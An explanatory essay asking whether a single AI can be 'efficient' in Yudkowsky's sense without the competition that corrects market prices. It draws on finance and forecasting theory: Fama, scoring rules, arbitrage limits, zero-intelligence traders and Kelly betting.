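# Whether a single AI can be efficient without a market's competition

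## What it means for a market or an AI to be efficient

In economics, a market is efficient if its prices already reflect the available information, so that nobody can use that information to predict where the prices will go next. Someone who feels sure that a large company's shares are too cheap should therefore suspect their own reasoning before they suspect the price, because thousands of other people have looked at the same company with money at stake. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that people should likewise not expect to foresee the mistakes of a sufficiently capable AI, and should take an apparent mistake as a sign that they have missed something.

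Competing traders set a share price and profit by correcting its errors, while an AI's answer comes from one trained system and nobody trades against it. If competition is the reason to defer to prices, that reason may not extend to the AI's answers.

### Efficient relative to whom

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of machines smarter than people, explained the comparison in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. He defines an agent as efficient, relative to an observer and within a domain, if it never makes an error that the observer could systematically predict. An efficient agent can still make many errors, as long as the observer could not have predicted them.

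His standard example is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. Nobody should expect even a superintelligent machine to get this number exactly right. But it would be odd to announce beforehand that the machine will guess 10% too high, since whatever reasoning leads a person to that correction is open to the machine as well. Yudkowsky calls this property of estimates epistemic efficiency. In symbols, if X is the true value, a is the agent's estimate and I is everything the observer knows, then

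E[X − a | I] = 0.

Given what the observer knows, the expected error is zero.

The condition concerns the average error, so a price can meet it even when the likely direction of its next move is known. Suppose a share has a 90% chance of rising by $1 tomorrow and a 10% chance of falling by $9. Someone who bets on a rise will usually be right but will make nothing on average. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this pattern to explain how stock markets can rise on most days and still be unpredictable in the relevant sense. Their explanation appears in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

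Choices can be efficient too. An agent is instrumentally efficient, relative to an observer, if the observer cannot find a better way to achieve the agent's goals than the one the agent picks. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with chess in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, from If Anyone Builds It. When Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, makes a move that looks bad, an ordinary opponent looks for what they overlooked. The opponent is presuming efficiency, which means doubting your own analysis when it disagrees with the system's.

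Only a large gap in ability justifies the reaction. A player who is somewhat better than you will usually beat you but will still make blunders that you correctly recognise. The gap also depends on which two players are compared. Carlsen's moves are efficient relative to a club player but not relative to Stockfish, a chess program that no human can match.

Yudkowsky uses the definition largely to screen predictions about AI. If someone predicts that a machine built to maximise paperclips will adopt plan X, and a listener can think of a plan Y that would yield more paperclips, the prediction is probably wrong. If the machine does choose X, the listener should conclude that they missed a flaw in Y or a merit in X.

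Markets are a precedent for efficient estimates, such as share prices, but not for efficient choices. No one knows how to set up a market that would design a nuclear reactor so well that nobody could name a better design. Arbital's precedent for efficient choices is the chess program, though Yudkowsky limits the claim to ordinary players, since a grandmaster with hours to think might find a better move. Companies are not efficient. A company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive or drops a policy that investors had long considered a mistake. Until then, none of those investors could make money by fixing the problem.

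One commenter on the entry objected that hardly any argument about superintelligence requires such a strong property. An efficient machine is close to being smarter than the observer in every way, but a machine could be dangerous or valuable while being smarter in only some ways. The reply was that efficiency is indeed "often overpowered as an assumption" for the conclusion at hand, but should still be expected from enough raw cognitive power. Because the definition covers every error that the observer could predict within the domain, one error that the observer can reliably predict is enough to show that a system is not efficient, however impressive it is elsewhere.

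### The claim about prices

The standard statement of the efficient market hypothesis comes from Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, who called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. He added at once that the phrase is too general to test. To make it testable he fixed a set of information, Φ, and looked at the excess return z: what a share actually earned, minus what investors should have expected it to earn given Φ. The market is efficient with respect to Φ if

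E[z | Φ] = 0,

in which case no trading rule that uses only Φ can be expected to earn more than the normal return. Φ might hold nothing but past prices (the weak form of the hypothesis), or all public information (the semi-strong form), or private information as well (the strong form). Fama found no important evidence against the weak and semi-strong forms. He also described the full hypothesis as an extreme one that he did not expect to be literally true.

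Fama's condition becomes Yudkowsky's if an observer's knowledge replaces Φ and an error of estimate replaces the excess return. Economists had already made much the same substitution for forecasts. Timmermann and Granger (2002), in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting*, note that tests of market efficiency mirror tests of whether a forecast makes the best use of a given set of information. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices this way. If a forecast already reflects everything known at the time, its next revision should be unrelated to its last one. In fifty of his fifty-one tests, the revisions were positively correlated. A forecast that had gone up tended to go up again, so an observer who knew only the past forecasts could have partly predicted the next revision.

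Prices are harder to test than forecasts in one respect, because an economist measuring an excess return must first decide what return was normal for the risk. A surprising result may mean only that this decision was wrong. Fama calls this the joint hypothesis problem. In his interview with Walker, *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, he insists that nobody can judge whether prices reflect information without taking a stance on what the price should be. An AI's forecast of rain can be checked without such a judgment, by seeing whether it rained.

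In finance, "efficient" refers only to information, as Cochrane and Moskowitz stress in *Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance*. An efficient market can be unfair, can coexist with badly regulated banks, and can crash, so long as nobody could have predicted the crash. Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred the name "inexploitable prices", but that term better describes a slightly different property. A price is inexploitable if it offers no reliable profit to a stated set of trading strategies, and such a price can still be wrong. Rubinstein (2000), in *Rational Markets*, gives the example of an overpriced stock that is too costly to bet against. Stout (2004), in *The Mechanisms of Market Inefficiency*, separates the claim that nobody can profit from public information from the stronger claim that prices match the best possible estimates of value, and complains that finance writers conflate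 the two. Anyone who concludes that an AI's answers are right because nobody has managed to beat them makes the same mistake.

### Keeping score of probabilities

A dry day does not show that a forecaster was wrong to give rain a 70% chance. Finding errors in probabilities therefore requires keeping records and relies mainly on three concepts.

A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true belief. The obvious way to score forecasts fails this requirement. Suppose the reward equals the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, and suppose it believes rain is 80% likely. Honest reporting earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. Claiming certainty earns 0.8, so exaggeration pays. (The example is from If Anyone Builds It, where the honest figure appears as 0.64, without the second term.) The Brier score, named after the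 meteorologist who proposed it in 1950, repairs the fault with a penalty of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the forecaster's true belief is q, its expected penalty is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²,

which is smallest when p = q. With a belief of 80%, honesty costs 0.16 and a claim of certainty costs 0.20. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) uses the Brier score to grade the forecasts of language models. The logarithmic score, which charges −log of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also proper, and developers train language models on it.

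Yudkowsky and Soares hold that logarithmic scoring is roughly the only good way to score predictions, because it gives the same total whether a forecaster treats the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or two. That is an advantage, but it does not settle which of two flawed forecasters is better. Different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, and only a perfect forecaster comes first under all of them.

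A forecaster is calibrated if events given probability p happen a fraction p of the time. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) illustrates how little this guarantees with an example in which rain falls on every odd day and never on an even one. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their average Brier scores are 0 and 0.25 respectively. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration score, which measures how far each stated probability lies from the frequency that followed it, and a refinement score, which measures how mixed the outcomes were among days that got the same forecast. The refinement score reflects knowledge of the weather. A forecaster can achieve calibration without such knowledge by using a randomised procedure that Foster and Vohra published in 1998. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) concludes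 that calibration alone cannot distinguish an expert from an uninformative method.

Miscalibration matters for efficiency because it is the simplest kind of predictable error. If it rains on only 40% of the days when a forecaster says 70%, anyone who keeps a tally can replace each 70% with 40% and cut the average penalty on those days from 0.33 to 0.24. Foster and Hart prove that a corrector can secure this gain in the long run without hindsight, by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that got the same forecast. So a badly calibrated AI is not efficient relative to someone who keeps such a tally. Good calibration rules out only the errors that this tally would reveal. The forecaster who says 50% every day is well calibrated, but an observer who has noticed that rainy and dry days alternate can predict every one of its errors.

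Regret measures how much worse a forecaster scored than the best member of a comparison group. Over six days of the alternating weather, the 50% forecaster collects a total Brier penalty of 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. Its regret is zero against forecasters who always repeat one number, because none of them does better. If the group also includes the forecaster who knows the pattern, the regret is 1.5 and grows by 0.25 every day. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) calls a method "no-regret" if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average regret per round approaches zero. This guarantee is stronger when the comparison group contains better forecasters.

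### Two grounds for deference

Rubinstein calls it "almost always a folly" for a lone investor without inside information to believe that prices are far wrong. Either a known mechanism that removes errors or a record of failed attempts to beat the system could justify such a strong default.

*SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that 79% of actively managed funds that invest in large American companies did worse than the S&P 500 index in 2025, and 67% did worse in the first half of 2026. There were only three years out of 25 in which most of these funds beat the index, according to Indexology Blog's *Measuring the Managers* (2026). Returns are counted after fees, so fees, not bad judgement, explain some of the shortfall. Emerging-market funds did better, with only 38% falling short of their index in the first half of 2026. Even so, the managers who fell short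 were professionals with strong incentives to beat their index.

A record is evidence only about the people who tried and the methods they used. Knowing the mechanism that removes errors gives some reason to expect that errors nobody has looked for yet will disappear too. It also gives a reason to stop trusting the market or AI wherever that mechanism cannot operate. An amateur needs only the record to justify deferring to a chess program, since everyone like them loses to it, but there is no record to justify deferring to a new AI on a new kind of question.

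Three mechanisms reduce errors in market prices. First, traders can profit by correcting them. If Nintendo's shares sold for a dollar because nobody in finance had heard of Super Mario, the first fund to find out would buy shares and push the price up. Timmermann and Granger observe that predictable patterns in prices disappear in this way once enough investors discover them. Second, traders who are often wrong lose influence. According to a review of Andrei Shleifer's book *Inefficient Markets*, Milton Friedman argued that irrational speculators lose money and so soon cease to matter. Third, traders' errors are to some degree independent because traders draw on different information, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the price.

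A single AI has none of these features by default. A user who notices that its estimates run 10% low can profit from knowing this, but doing so doesn't correct the estimates. No part of the system loses money when it is wrong. All its answers come from the same trained network, so a thousand answers to one question are not independent opinions. Developers can try to supply substitutes, most obviously training, which penalises wrong predictions. The AI might also find and fix its own errors, as Yudkowsky assumes in his argument about the hydrogen atoms. That is a claim about a single reasoner, so the failure of fund managers to beat the S&P 500 is no evidence for it.

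## How trading removes errors from prices, and when it does not

Suppose the public information about a company implies that its shares are worth $50, but they sell for $40. An analyst at one fund works this out, and the fund starts to buy. It takes the shares on offer at $40, then has to pay $41 to owners who want more, then $42. Each purchase removes the cheapest remaining offer, so the price climbs and the profit on the next share shrinks from $10 to $9 to $8. The fund stops near $50, because there is no profit left to make. No one else has to read the company's accounts for this to happen, and anyone who looks up the price the next morning benefits from the analysis for free.

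When a share is overpriced, a fund can sell it short. The fund borrows shares from an owner, sells them at $60, and plans to buy them back at $50 before returning them. Its selling pushes the price down.

Both trades are risky because the $50 is only an estimate. Textbook arbitrage avoids this risk by buying and selling the same thing at once. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives a hypothetical example of two identical contracts for German government bonds, priced at DM240,000 in London and DM245,000 in Frankfurt. An arbitrageur buys in London and sells in Frankfurt. If both prices then move to DM242,500, the arbitrageur gains DM2,500 in each city. This trade does not require an estimate of what the bonds are worth, because two different prices for the same contract cannot both be right.

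A few informed traders can be enough. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models a market in which some traders pay to learn about a share's future return and the rest see only its price. As the information for sale becomes more precise, the price comes closer to revealing all of it, while the fraction of traders who buy it shrinks towards zero. Traders who are nearly certain of the return trade in very large amounts, so a few of them move the price as far as many less certain traders would.

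Traders need capital to correct a price, and new traders must be free to enter the market. A fund with no rivals could buy slowly and keep the price near $40 for months. If its analyst overlooked the company, no other trader would be there to correct the price.

### Traders who bid at random

If a few informed traders can remove errors from prices, the others may need very little intelligence. *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) tested a market in which no trader had any intelligence.

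Sunder (2023) recalls how this came about in *The importance of structural rationality*. He and Gode ran a market in which six buyers and six sellers, mostly business students, traded an unnamed good. Each seller knew only what their own units cost, and each buyer knew only what a unit was worth to them. They traded by double auction, where buyers post bids and sellers post asking prices at any time, and a trade happens as soon as a bid meets an ask. Supply and demand crossed between $82 and $86, and the students' prices soon settled in the low eighties.

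The students then wrote programs to trade for them and wanted to compete against one written by their teachers. In Gode and Sunder's one-line program, a seller asked a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random amount between zero and its value. It had no memory and did not learn or attempt arbitrage. Twelve copies trading with each other captured about 99% of the possible gains, virtually the same as the students, and Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug.

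The 99% is a measure of allocative efficiency, which is the total gain that traders made divided by the largest total they could have made. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, gives a small example. Buyers value five units at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and sellers' costs are 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The best outcome matches the keenest buyers with the cheapest sellers for three trades, and the total gain is

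(10 − 1) + (8 − 3) + (6 − 5) = 15.

If instead the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on, nobody loses money but the total gain is only 5. Refusing losses is therefore not enough; the auction also has to match the right buyers with the right sellers, which it does by giving priority to the highest bid and the lowest ask. A buyer who draws bids at random between 0 and 10 will usually outbid one who draws them between 0 and 2. According to Sunder, random traders achieve an expected efficiency of at least 50% if the auction stops after one round, and at least 81% with further rounds.

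Gode and Sunder called the no-loss rule a budget constraint and treated it as part of the market's discipline. Gjerstad and Shachat (2021), in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, reject this description. A budget limits what a buyer can pay, but a buyer with $100 who values the good at $60 can still bid $80. To prevent this, the organisers would have to discover the buyer's private valuation, then find and confiscate any spare cash. The random program never makes such a bid because Gode and Sunder built the refusal of losing trades into the program itself. Without that restriction, the random traders' efficiency was low.

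Sunder regards the no-loss condition as so weak that it hardly differs from a rule that traders must settle their accounts. But a settlement rule only stops people who run out of money, and Gjerstad and Shachat seem right that these traders know exactly what the good is worth to them and never act against that knowledge. The auction's rules also contribute to efficiency. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* drops Gode and Sunder's assumption about how the programs draw new bids, and finds that refusing losses then no longer secures allocative efficiency.

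More important for a comparison with AI, the 99% figure does not measure whether prices were accurate. When the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 1, the total gain is 9 whether the price is 2 or 9, because the price only divides the gain between them. Gjerstad and Shachat ran the random traders for 150 trading periods and found a median standard deviation of 8.53 in prices, compared with 1.70 in markets with human traders.

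The random traders' prices tend to finish near the point where supply and demand cross because the keenest buyers and the sellers with the lowest costs usually trade first and leave, and those who remain can only agree on prices close to that point. In *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand*, Brewer, Huang and colleagues (1999) disabled this mechanism by passing each used valuation or cost on to another participant, so that supply and demand never ran down. Human traders' prices still converged, but the programs' prices did not. However, convergence doesn't seem to take much skill. Gjerstad and Shachat report a standard deviation of 1.74, close to the human figure, for simulated traders that estimate from past bids and asks how likely an offer is to succeed and then choose the most profitable one.

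A price that converges in these experiments summarises valuations that the traders already hold, whereas a share price requires a forecast of earnings that nobody knows yet. The evidence on assets with uncertain payoffs is mixed. Sunder cites his work with Karim Jamal, in which markets for such assets reached the same equilibrium whether traders updated their beliefs correctly or used biased rules of thumb. In *Asset price bubbles and crashes with near-zero-intelligence traders*, random traders with slightly more structure traded assets in double auctions and produced bubbles and crashes like those in experiments with people. A good set of rules can evidently move goods to the people who value them most without much help from the traders, but it is a less dependable way to get an accurate estimate from poor estimators.

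### Why some error has to remain

Research costs money, but the stranger who looked up the $50 price benefited from it without paying. If prices always revealed everything the fund's analysts knew, the fund and all its competitors could dismiss their analysts and read the prices instead. But if nobody did any research, prices would contain no information, and the first fund to hire an analyst would make large profits. Neither situation can last, so Grossman and Stiglitz conclude that prices cannot be fully informative when information is costly.

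Their model escapes the paradox by adding noise. The price also moves for reasons unrelated to the share's value, such as a change in how many shares are for sale, so a trader who sees a high price cannot tell good news from scarce supply. Traders go on buying information until those who have it do no better, after paying for it, than those who don't. At that point

Var(u | P) / Var(u | θ) = e^(2ac),

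where u is the share's return, P is its price, θ is the information for sale, c is the cost of that information and a measures how strongly traders dislike risk. The left side compares the uncertainty facing someone who sees only the price with the uncertainty facing someone who paid. If ac is 0.05, the person who sees only the price faces a variance about 10.5% higher. Cheaper information narrows the gap. More noise does not widen it, which is surprising until one works through the incentives: noise makes information more profitable, more traders buy it, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

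Grossman and Stiglitz call the result an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". A price can therefore be efficient relative to people who have done no research but slightly inefficient relative to people who have paid for some. The profits the researchers make from this inefficiency fund the research that keeps the price efficient for everyone else.

An AI need not have this problem. The paradox arises because a trader's research affects the price, which reveals it to people who did not pay for it. A developer that charges for answers earns its income directly, so it can pay for accuracy without leaving errors for others to profit from. But it also lacks a crowd of outsiders whose living depends on finding the errors.

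### Running out of money before the price corrects

In the German bond example, suppose the Frankfurt price rises to DM250,000 before it falls. The trade is now more attractive than before, but the exchange immediately demands DM5,000 from the arbitrageur. An arbitrageur with enough money can pay and wait for the price to fall, but one without it has to close the position at a loss.

Shleifer and Vishny argue that this danger is worse because professional arbitrageurs mostly invest other people's money. Their clients don't understand the trades, so when they see a loss, they suspect incompetence and withdraw funds, just when the expected profit is highest.

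In their numerical example, an asset is certain to be worth 1 in the end, but pessimistic traders on their own would push its price down to 0.7. Arbitrageurs spend all of the 0.2 they have, which lifts the price to 0.9. (In the model this is their best policy as long as they put the chance of a further fall below 35%.) Then the pessimism deepens, so that without arbitrage the price would be 0.6. The arbitrageurs could hold the price at 0.8 if they still had 0.2, but the falling price and client withdrawals have cut their funds to about 0.164, so the price drops to 0.764. Anyone who buys now will earn 31%, compared with 11% at the earlier price, but the arbitrageurs own less of the asset than before because they had to sell some to pay their clients.

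Some arbitrageurs have money that clients cannot withdraw, and others spread their bets widely enough to survive one bad trade. Shleifer and Vishny accept this, but expect that after a large enough shock most specialists in a market will already have committed their capital, and that outsiders will lack the expertise to replace them. Arbitrageurs may still make money on average and usually push prices the right way, but Shleifer and Vishny argue that arbitrage is least effective when prices are furthest from their true values. An investor who sees an enormous mispricing during a panic therefore has somewhat less reason than usual to assume that they are wrong.

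### Wrong prices that nobody can exploit

Sometimes an informed trader cannot place the bet, or would have to pay too much to do so. Gromb and Vayanos (2010), in *Limits of Arbitrage*, include the cost of short selling among the main obstacles to arbitrage, along with risk and limits on borrowing and on investors' capital. Rubinstein's overpriced stock was too costly to bet against, and houses are even harder to bet against.

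Suppose ten houses are for sale in a town. Fifteen buyers believe that a house there is worth $500,000, while a thousand investors have good evidence that prices will soon fall to $300,000. The fifteen bid against each other, and ten of them pay about $500,000. The investors can refuse to buy, but nobody will lend them a house to sell, so they cannot profit from knowing that the price is too high. If the houses had been on sale for $200,000, any of the thousand could have profited by buying them. In such a market, prices can stay too high much more easily than too low.

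Fees and betting limits can also stop traders from correcting a price. At one point in the 2016 US presidential campaign, the prediction market PredictIt gave Hillary Clinton a 60% chance of winning, while Betfair, a larger international market, gave her 80%. But PredictIt let a customer stake no more than $850 on a contract, and took 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals, so traders stood to make too little from closing the gap. Both prices could therefore be inexploitable even though at least one was wrong.

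### Companies, and a single AI

Yudkowsky's argument in Arbital that companies are not efficient depends on a different obstacle. Investors can price a company's mistake correctly for years without being able to fix it. Suppose a company would be worth $100 a share under good management but is worth $80 under its present chief executive, and every investor knows it. The shares sell for $80, which is the correct price, so only someone who can replace the chief executive can profit from knowing about the bad management. When the board finally replaces the chief executive, the shares jump to $100, but the old price was still correct because it had allowed for the bad management.

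An investor could buy enough shares to outvote the board, and some do. But that is slow and expensive, and the other shareholders gain just as much per share without contributing to the campaign. So outsiders can profit by correcting a company, but only rarely. Yudkowsky also notes that most companies don't run internal prediction markets. One reader of the entry wondered why no company had tried this and outcompeted the rest. Badly run companies do lose to competitors, just as bad traders lose money, but it can take many years.

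A single AI resembles the badly run company in that outsiders can act on its mistakes without correcting them. A builder who knows that an AI underestimates costs can price jobs more sensibly than rivals who trust it. Unlike the investor in the company, the builder profits from this knowledge, but only while the AI stays wrong, so the builder has good reason to keep quiet. A trader who finds an underpriced share cannot keep the correction private in this way, because buying the share raises its price.

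If the AI's estimates influence a market price, arbitrageurs may correct the price, but the AI will go on producing the same estimates.

This argument removes one reason to expect an AI to be efficient, but it does not prove that the AI is inefficient. Yudkowsky can consistently deny that companies are efficient and still expect a sufficiently capable AI to be. A company's mistakes often survive because the people who see them cannot fix them, and a chief executive may prefer to leave them alone. This may not apply to an AI, because the part of a single reasoner that notices an error might also produce the answer.

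### What a substitute for arbitrage would need

A developer who wants outsiders to correct an AI has to let them ask it their own questions and learn the true answers soon enough to compare. Entry should also be open, because if the developer chooses the only testing team, nobody else will find the errors that team overlooks, as with the fund that has no rivals.

Outsiders also need enough incentive to make searching worthwhile. If the developer pays only for errors found, people will stop searching once errors become rare, leaving some unfound. This is the Grossman-Stiglitz problem again. The developer could avoid it by paying people whether or not they find anything, but would then have to judge whether they searched well.

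The hardest condition for a substitute for trading to meet is the power to change the AI's output. In a market, the trade that earns a profit also moves the price, and a more confident trader can move it further by trading more. Someone who reports a fault in an AI has to persuade the developer, who may not believe the report or may fix only the example in it. Even a program that acts as an artificial arbitrageur, searching an AI's forecasts for contradictions, corrects nothing until its findings are used to change the forecasts. The substitute must also be able to lower estimates as well as raise them, whereas the investors in the housing example could not push prices down, and it must not weaken when the error is largest.

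## How inaccurate traders lose influence

A price can improve even when no trader notices that it is wrong. Traders with bad forecasts lose money to traders with better ones, so their next bets are smaller and move the price less. In economics, the market selection hypothesis is the claim that markets come to reflect accurate beliefs in this way.

Economists often model firms as if they all maximised profit, although many clearly don't. The idea that inaccurate traders lose influence began as a defence of this assumption. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) traces the usual defence to Armen Alchian, who argued in 1950 that how a firm became profitable doesn't matter, because firms that lose money disappear. Milton Friedman added in 1953 that economists could therefore treat profit maximisation as a summary of what survival requires. In 1964 Cootner applied the argument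 to share prices, reasoning that a group that forecasts better than average will grow richer, and its forecasts will then carry more weight in the price.

Alchian also saw the main limitation. He compared the economy to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. A trader only has to forecast better than the other traders, so if no trader is accurate, an inaccurate one will win.

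### Kelly betting

How quickly wealth changes hands depends on how much traders bet. A trader who stakes everything on each favourable gamble maximises expected profit but will almost certainly go bankrupt, while one who stakes a small fixed sum stays solvent but gives up compound growth. Kelly betting, which John Kelly described in a 1956 paper, means staking the fraction of your wealth that makes your wealth grow fastest in the long run. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) analyses a prediction market in which every trader bets this way.

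Suppose a share pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, and that its price is m. A trader who gives the event a probability p above m should spend the fraction

(p − m) / (1 − m)

of their wealth on shares. A trader whose p is below m should spend the fraction (m − p)/m on opposing shares, which cost 1 − m and pay $1 if the event does not happen.

Suppose Ann believes an event is 80% likely, Ben believes it is 40% likely, and each has $100. At a price of $0.60, Ann spends half her money and gets 83⅓ shares. Ben spends a third of his on opposing shares at $0.40 and also gets 83⅓. Their bets match, so the market clears at that price. If the event happens, Ann ends up with $133.33 and Ben with $66.67.

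The same calculation works for any number of traders. A trader who owns a share w of all the wealth wants to buy an amount proportional to w(p − m), where a negative amount means opposing shares. Every bet needs someone on the other side, so these amounts must add up to zero. Since the wealth shares add up to 1, this gives

m = Σ wᵢpᵢ.

The price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. When the bets pay out, each trader's wealth is multiplied by a factor of p/m if the event happened, and (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it did not. Ann's factor in the example is 0.8/0.6, or four thirds.

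This is the same calculation as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities when evidence arrives. Imagine an observer who thinks Ann and Ben equally likely to have the right probability. When the event happens, the observer multiplies each one's probability of being right by the chance they gave the event, then divides by the overall chance of 0.6. Ann comes out at two thirds and Ben at one third, exactly their new shares of the wealth. The next price is

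⅔ × 0.8 + ⅓ × 0.4 = 0.667.

The price has risen from 0.60 although neither trader has changed their mind. If the event happens again, Ann's share rises to 80% and the price to 0.72.

Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 such traders with equal wealth and random, fixed beliefs. After 15 rounds, the event had happened 10 times, and the richest traders were those who believed its probability was near two thirds. The distribution of wealth matched the one a statistician would calculate by starting with every frequency equally likely and updating on the 15 results.

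Wealth can shift even before the outcome is known, if traders value their existing bets at the current price. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026) uses this to compare forecasting models while an event is still undecided. In one example, two models start with equal credibility and move to 45% and 55%. These early shifts are reliable only if the later price is a good guide to the outcome.

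### How much worse than the best trader

Nobody knows at the start which trader will forecast best, so the market has to spread its weight over all of them. The cost of doing so turns out to be small. Let L be the total logarithmic penalty of the market's prices over a series of events, and Lᵢ the total for trader i. Each event multiplies the trader's wealth by the probability they gave to what happened, divided by the probability the market gave it. Multiplying these factors together over all the events gives a final wealth share of

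wᵢ · e^(L − Lᵢ),

where wᵢ is the share the trader started with. Nobody can own more than all the wealth, so this is at most 1. Taking logarithms,

L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ).

With 1,000 traders who start out equal, the market's total penalty therefore exceeds the best trader's by at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. (The nat is the unit for logarithmic penalties that use natural logarithms.) This excess is called the market's regret against its best trader. A forecaster who says 50% for ten events incurs a penalty of about the same size. The limit stays the same however many events there are, so over 10,000 events the excess averages less than 0.001 nats per event. A million traders would raise the limit only to 13.8 nats. The proof assumes nothing about how the events come about, so the limit holds even if an adversary picks the outcomes.

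The formula also implies that the market's total penalty cannot be lower than its best trader's. The starting and final wealth shares both add up to 1, so at least one trader's factor e^(L − Lᵢ) must be 1 or more. That trader's total penalty is therefore no higher than the market's.

### One program can do the same

"The market is a Bayesian learner," write Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*. Their comparison also works in reverse. A programmer could store 1,000 forecasting rules, give each a weight of 0.001, forecast with the weighted average, and multiply the weights by the same factors after each event. The program would make exactly the same forecasts as 1,000 Kelly traders who used those rules. It would need no money and no rivals. (Logical induction extends the idea to a single reasoner with simulated traders inside it.)

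An AI therefore does not need competitors for this mechanism to work. It does need to find out how events turn out and to have at least one good rule among those it weighs. If an event happens half the time and every rule gives it a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, the weighted average cannot fall below 0.6. More data only moves the average closer to 0.6. A market whose traders all held those beliefs would have the same error, and trading among them would not remove it.

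Selection can also discard information that would have corrected an error. Suppose the true probability is 0.5, a pessimist believes 0.4 and an optimist believes 0.7. An average that gave the pessimist twice the optimist's weight would be exactly right, but wealth does not settle at those proportions. What matters is each trader's relative entropy,

I(p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

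which is the average extra logarithmic penalty per event for believing p when the truth is q. It is 0.020 for the pessimist and 0.087 for the optimist. The pessimist's wealth therefore grows by about 7% per event relative to the optimist's, and after 100 events the pessimist will typically be some 800 times richer. The price ends up at 0.4.

A programmer could include a rule that estimates the frequency from past outcomes instead of holding a fixed belief. In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) compare such learners with Bayesian traders who choose from a finite list of possible probabilities. They prove that a trader keeps a lasting share of the wealth only if their regret stays within a fixed amount of every competitor's. The learner's regret keeps growing, though only with the logarithm of time, so it loses nearly everything if the Bayesian's list contains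 the true probability. But if every entry on the list is even slightly wrong, the Bayesian's regret grows in proportion to time, and the Bayesian loses everything instead.

These two defeats are very different for someone who wants good forecasts, because the flexible learner's estimates still approach the truth while it loses its money, whereas the Bayesian with the wrong list keeps making the same error. An AI that cannot be sure its list contains the truth has good reason to accept the small disadvantage of flexibility.

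Even if the list of rules is complete, the program can forecast badly when the world changes. Suppose one rule forecasts 0.8 and another 0.2, and the event happens 80% of the time for 100 rounds, then 20% of the time for the next 100. By the end of the first period the second rule has almost no weight left, and it typically needs about another 100 rounds to match the first rule's weight. The program's forecasts stay close to 0.8 for most of that time. The bound still holds, but it guarantees little here because it compares the program with the best single rule over all 200 rounds, and both rules were badly wrong for half of them. Easley and colleagues fix this by adjusting the update to keep every rule's weight from getting too close to zero, so a rule that has lost weight can regain it quickly.

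### When accurate traders win

Kelly traders in the model reinvest everything, but real investors spend varying shares of their wealth. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, analyse which traders survive in a more general economy. Their work and related theorems by Alvaro Sandroni confirm that accurate traders win under three conditions.

- Markets are complete, meaning that traders can bet on or against every possible future state of the world.
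- Traders have equal discount factors, so they are equally willing to put off spending.
- Total consumption in the economy is bounded: it neither grows without limit nor shrinks to nothing.

Under these conditions, attitudes to risk don't affect who survives. The traders with the most accurate beliefs end up with all the wealth.

Patience can make up for inaccuracy if discount factors differ. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index,

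s = ln β − I(p),

where β is the discount factor, and prove that anyone whose index is below the highest loses everything in the long run. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.5. Ann believes 0.5 and spends 5% of her wealth each period, so β = 0.95 and her index is −0.051. Ben believes 0.4 but spends only 2%, which gives him an index of −0.041. Ben ends up with all the wealth, and the price goes to 0.4 even though Ann knew the right answer. If several traders tie for the highest index, the price may never settle down at all.

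Incomplete markets, such as the one in the town where nobody could sell a house short, cause a similar failure. Blume and Easley describe how optimists can bid up an asset so far that accurate traders see little reason to save. The accurate traders spend more now, so their wealth dwindles while the optimists keep saving. Inaccurate traders can also survive when research is costly, as the uninformed do in one version of the Grossman-Stiglitz market. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) likewise finds that whether less rational traders survive depends on how each type of trader affects the other's profits and on differences in the frictions they face.

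Even when all the conditions hold, selection can be slow. If the true probability is 0.5, a trader who believes it is 0.55 loses wealth relative to a perfectly accurate trader at only 0.5% per event. At that rate, the accurate trader needs about 900 events, or 75 years of monthly bets, to become 100 times richer than the other. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) models an economy in which traders die and new ones replace them. In this model, accurate traders die before their accuracy has made them rich, and the price reflects the beliefs of wealthy people who were right in the past.

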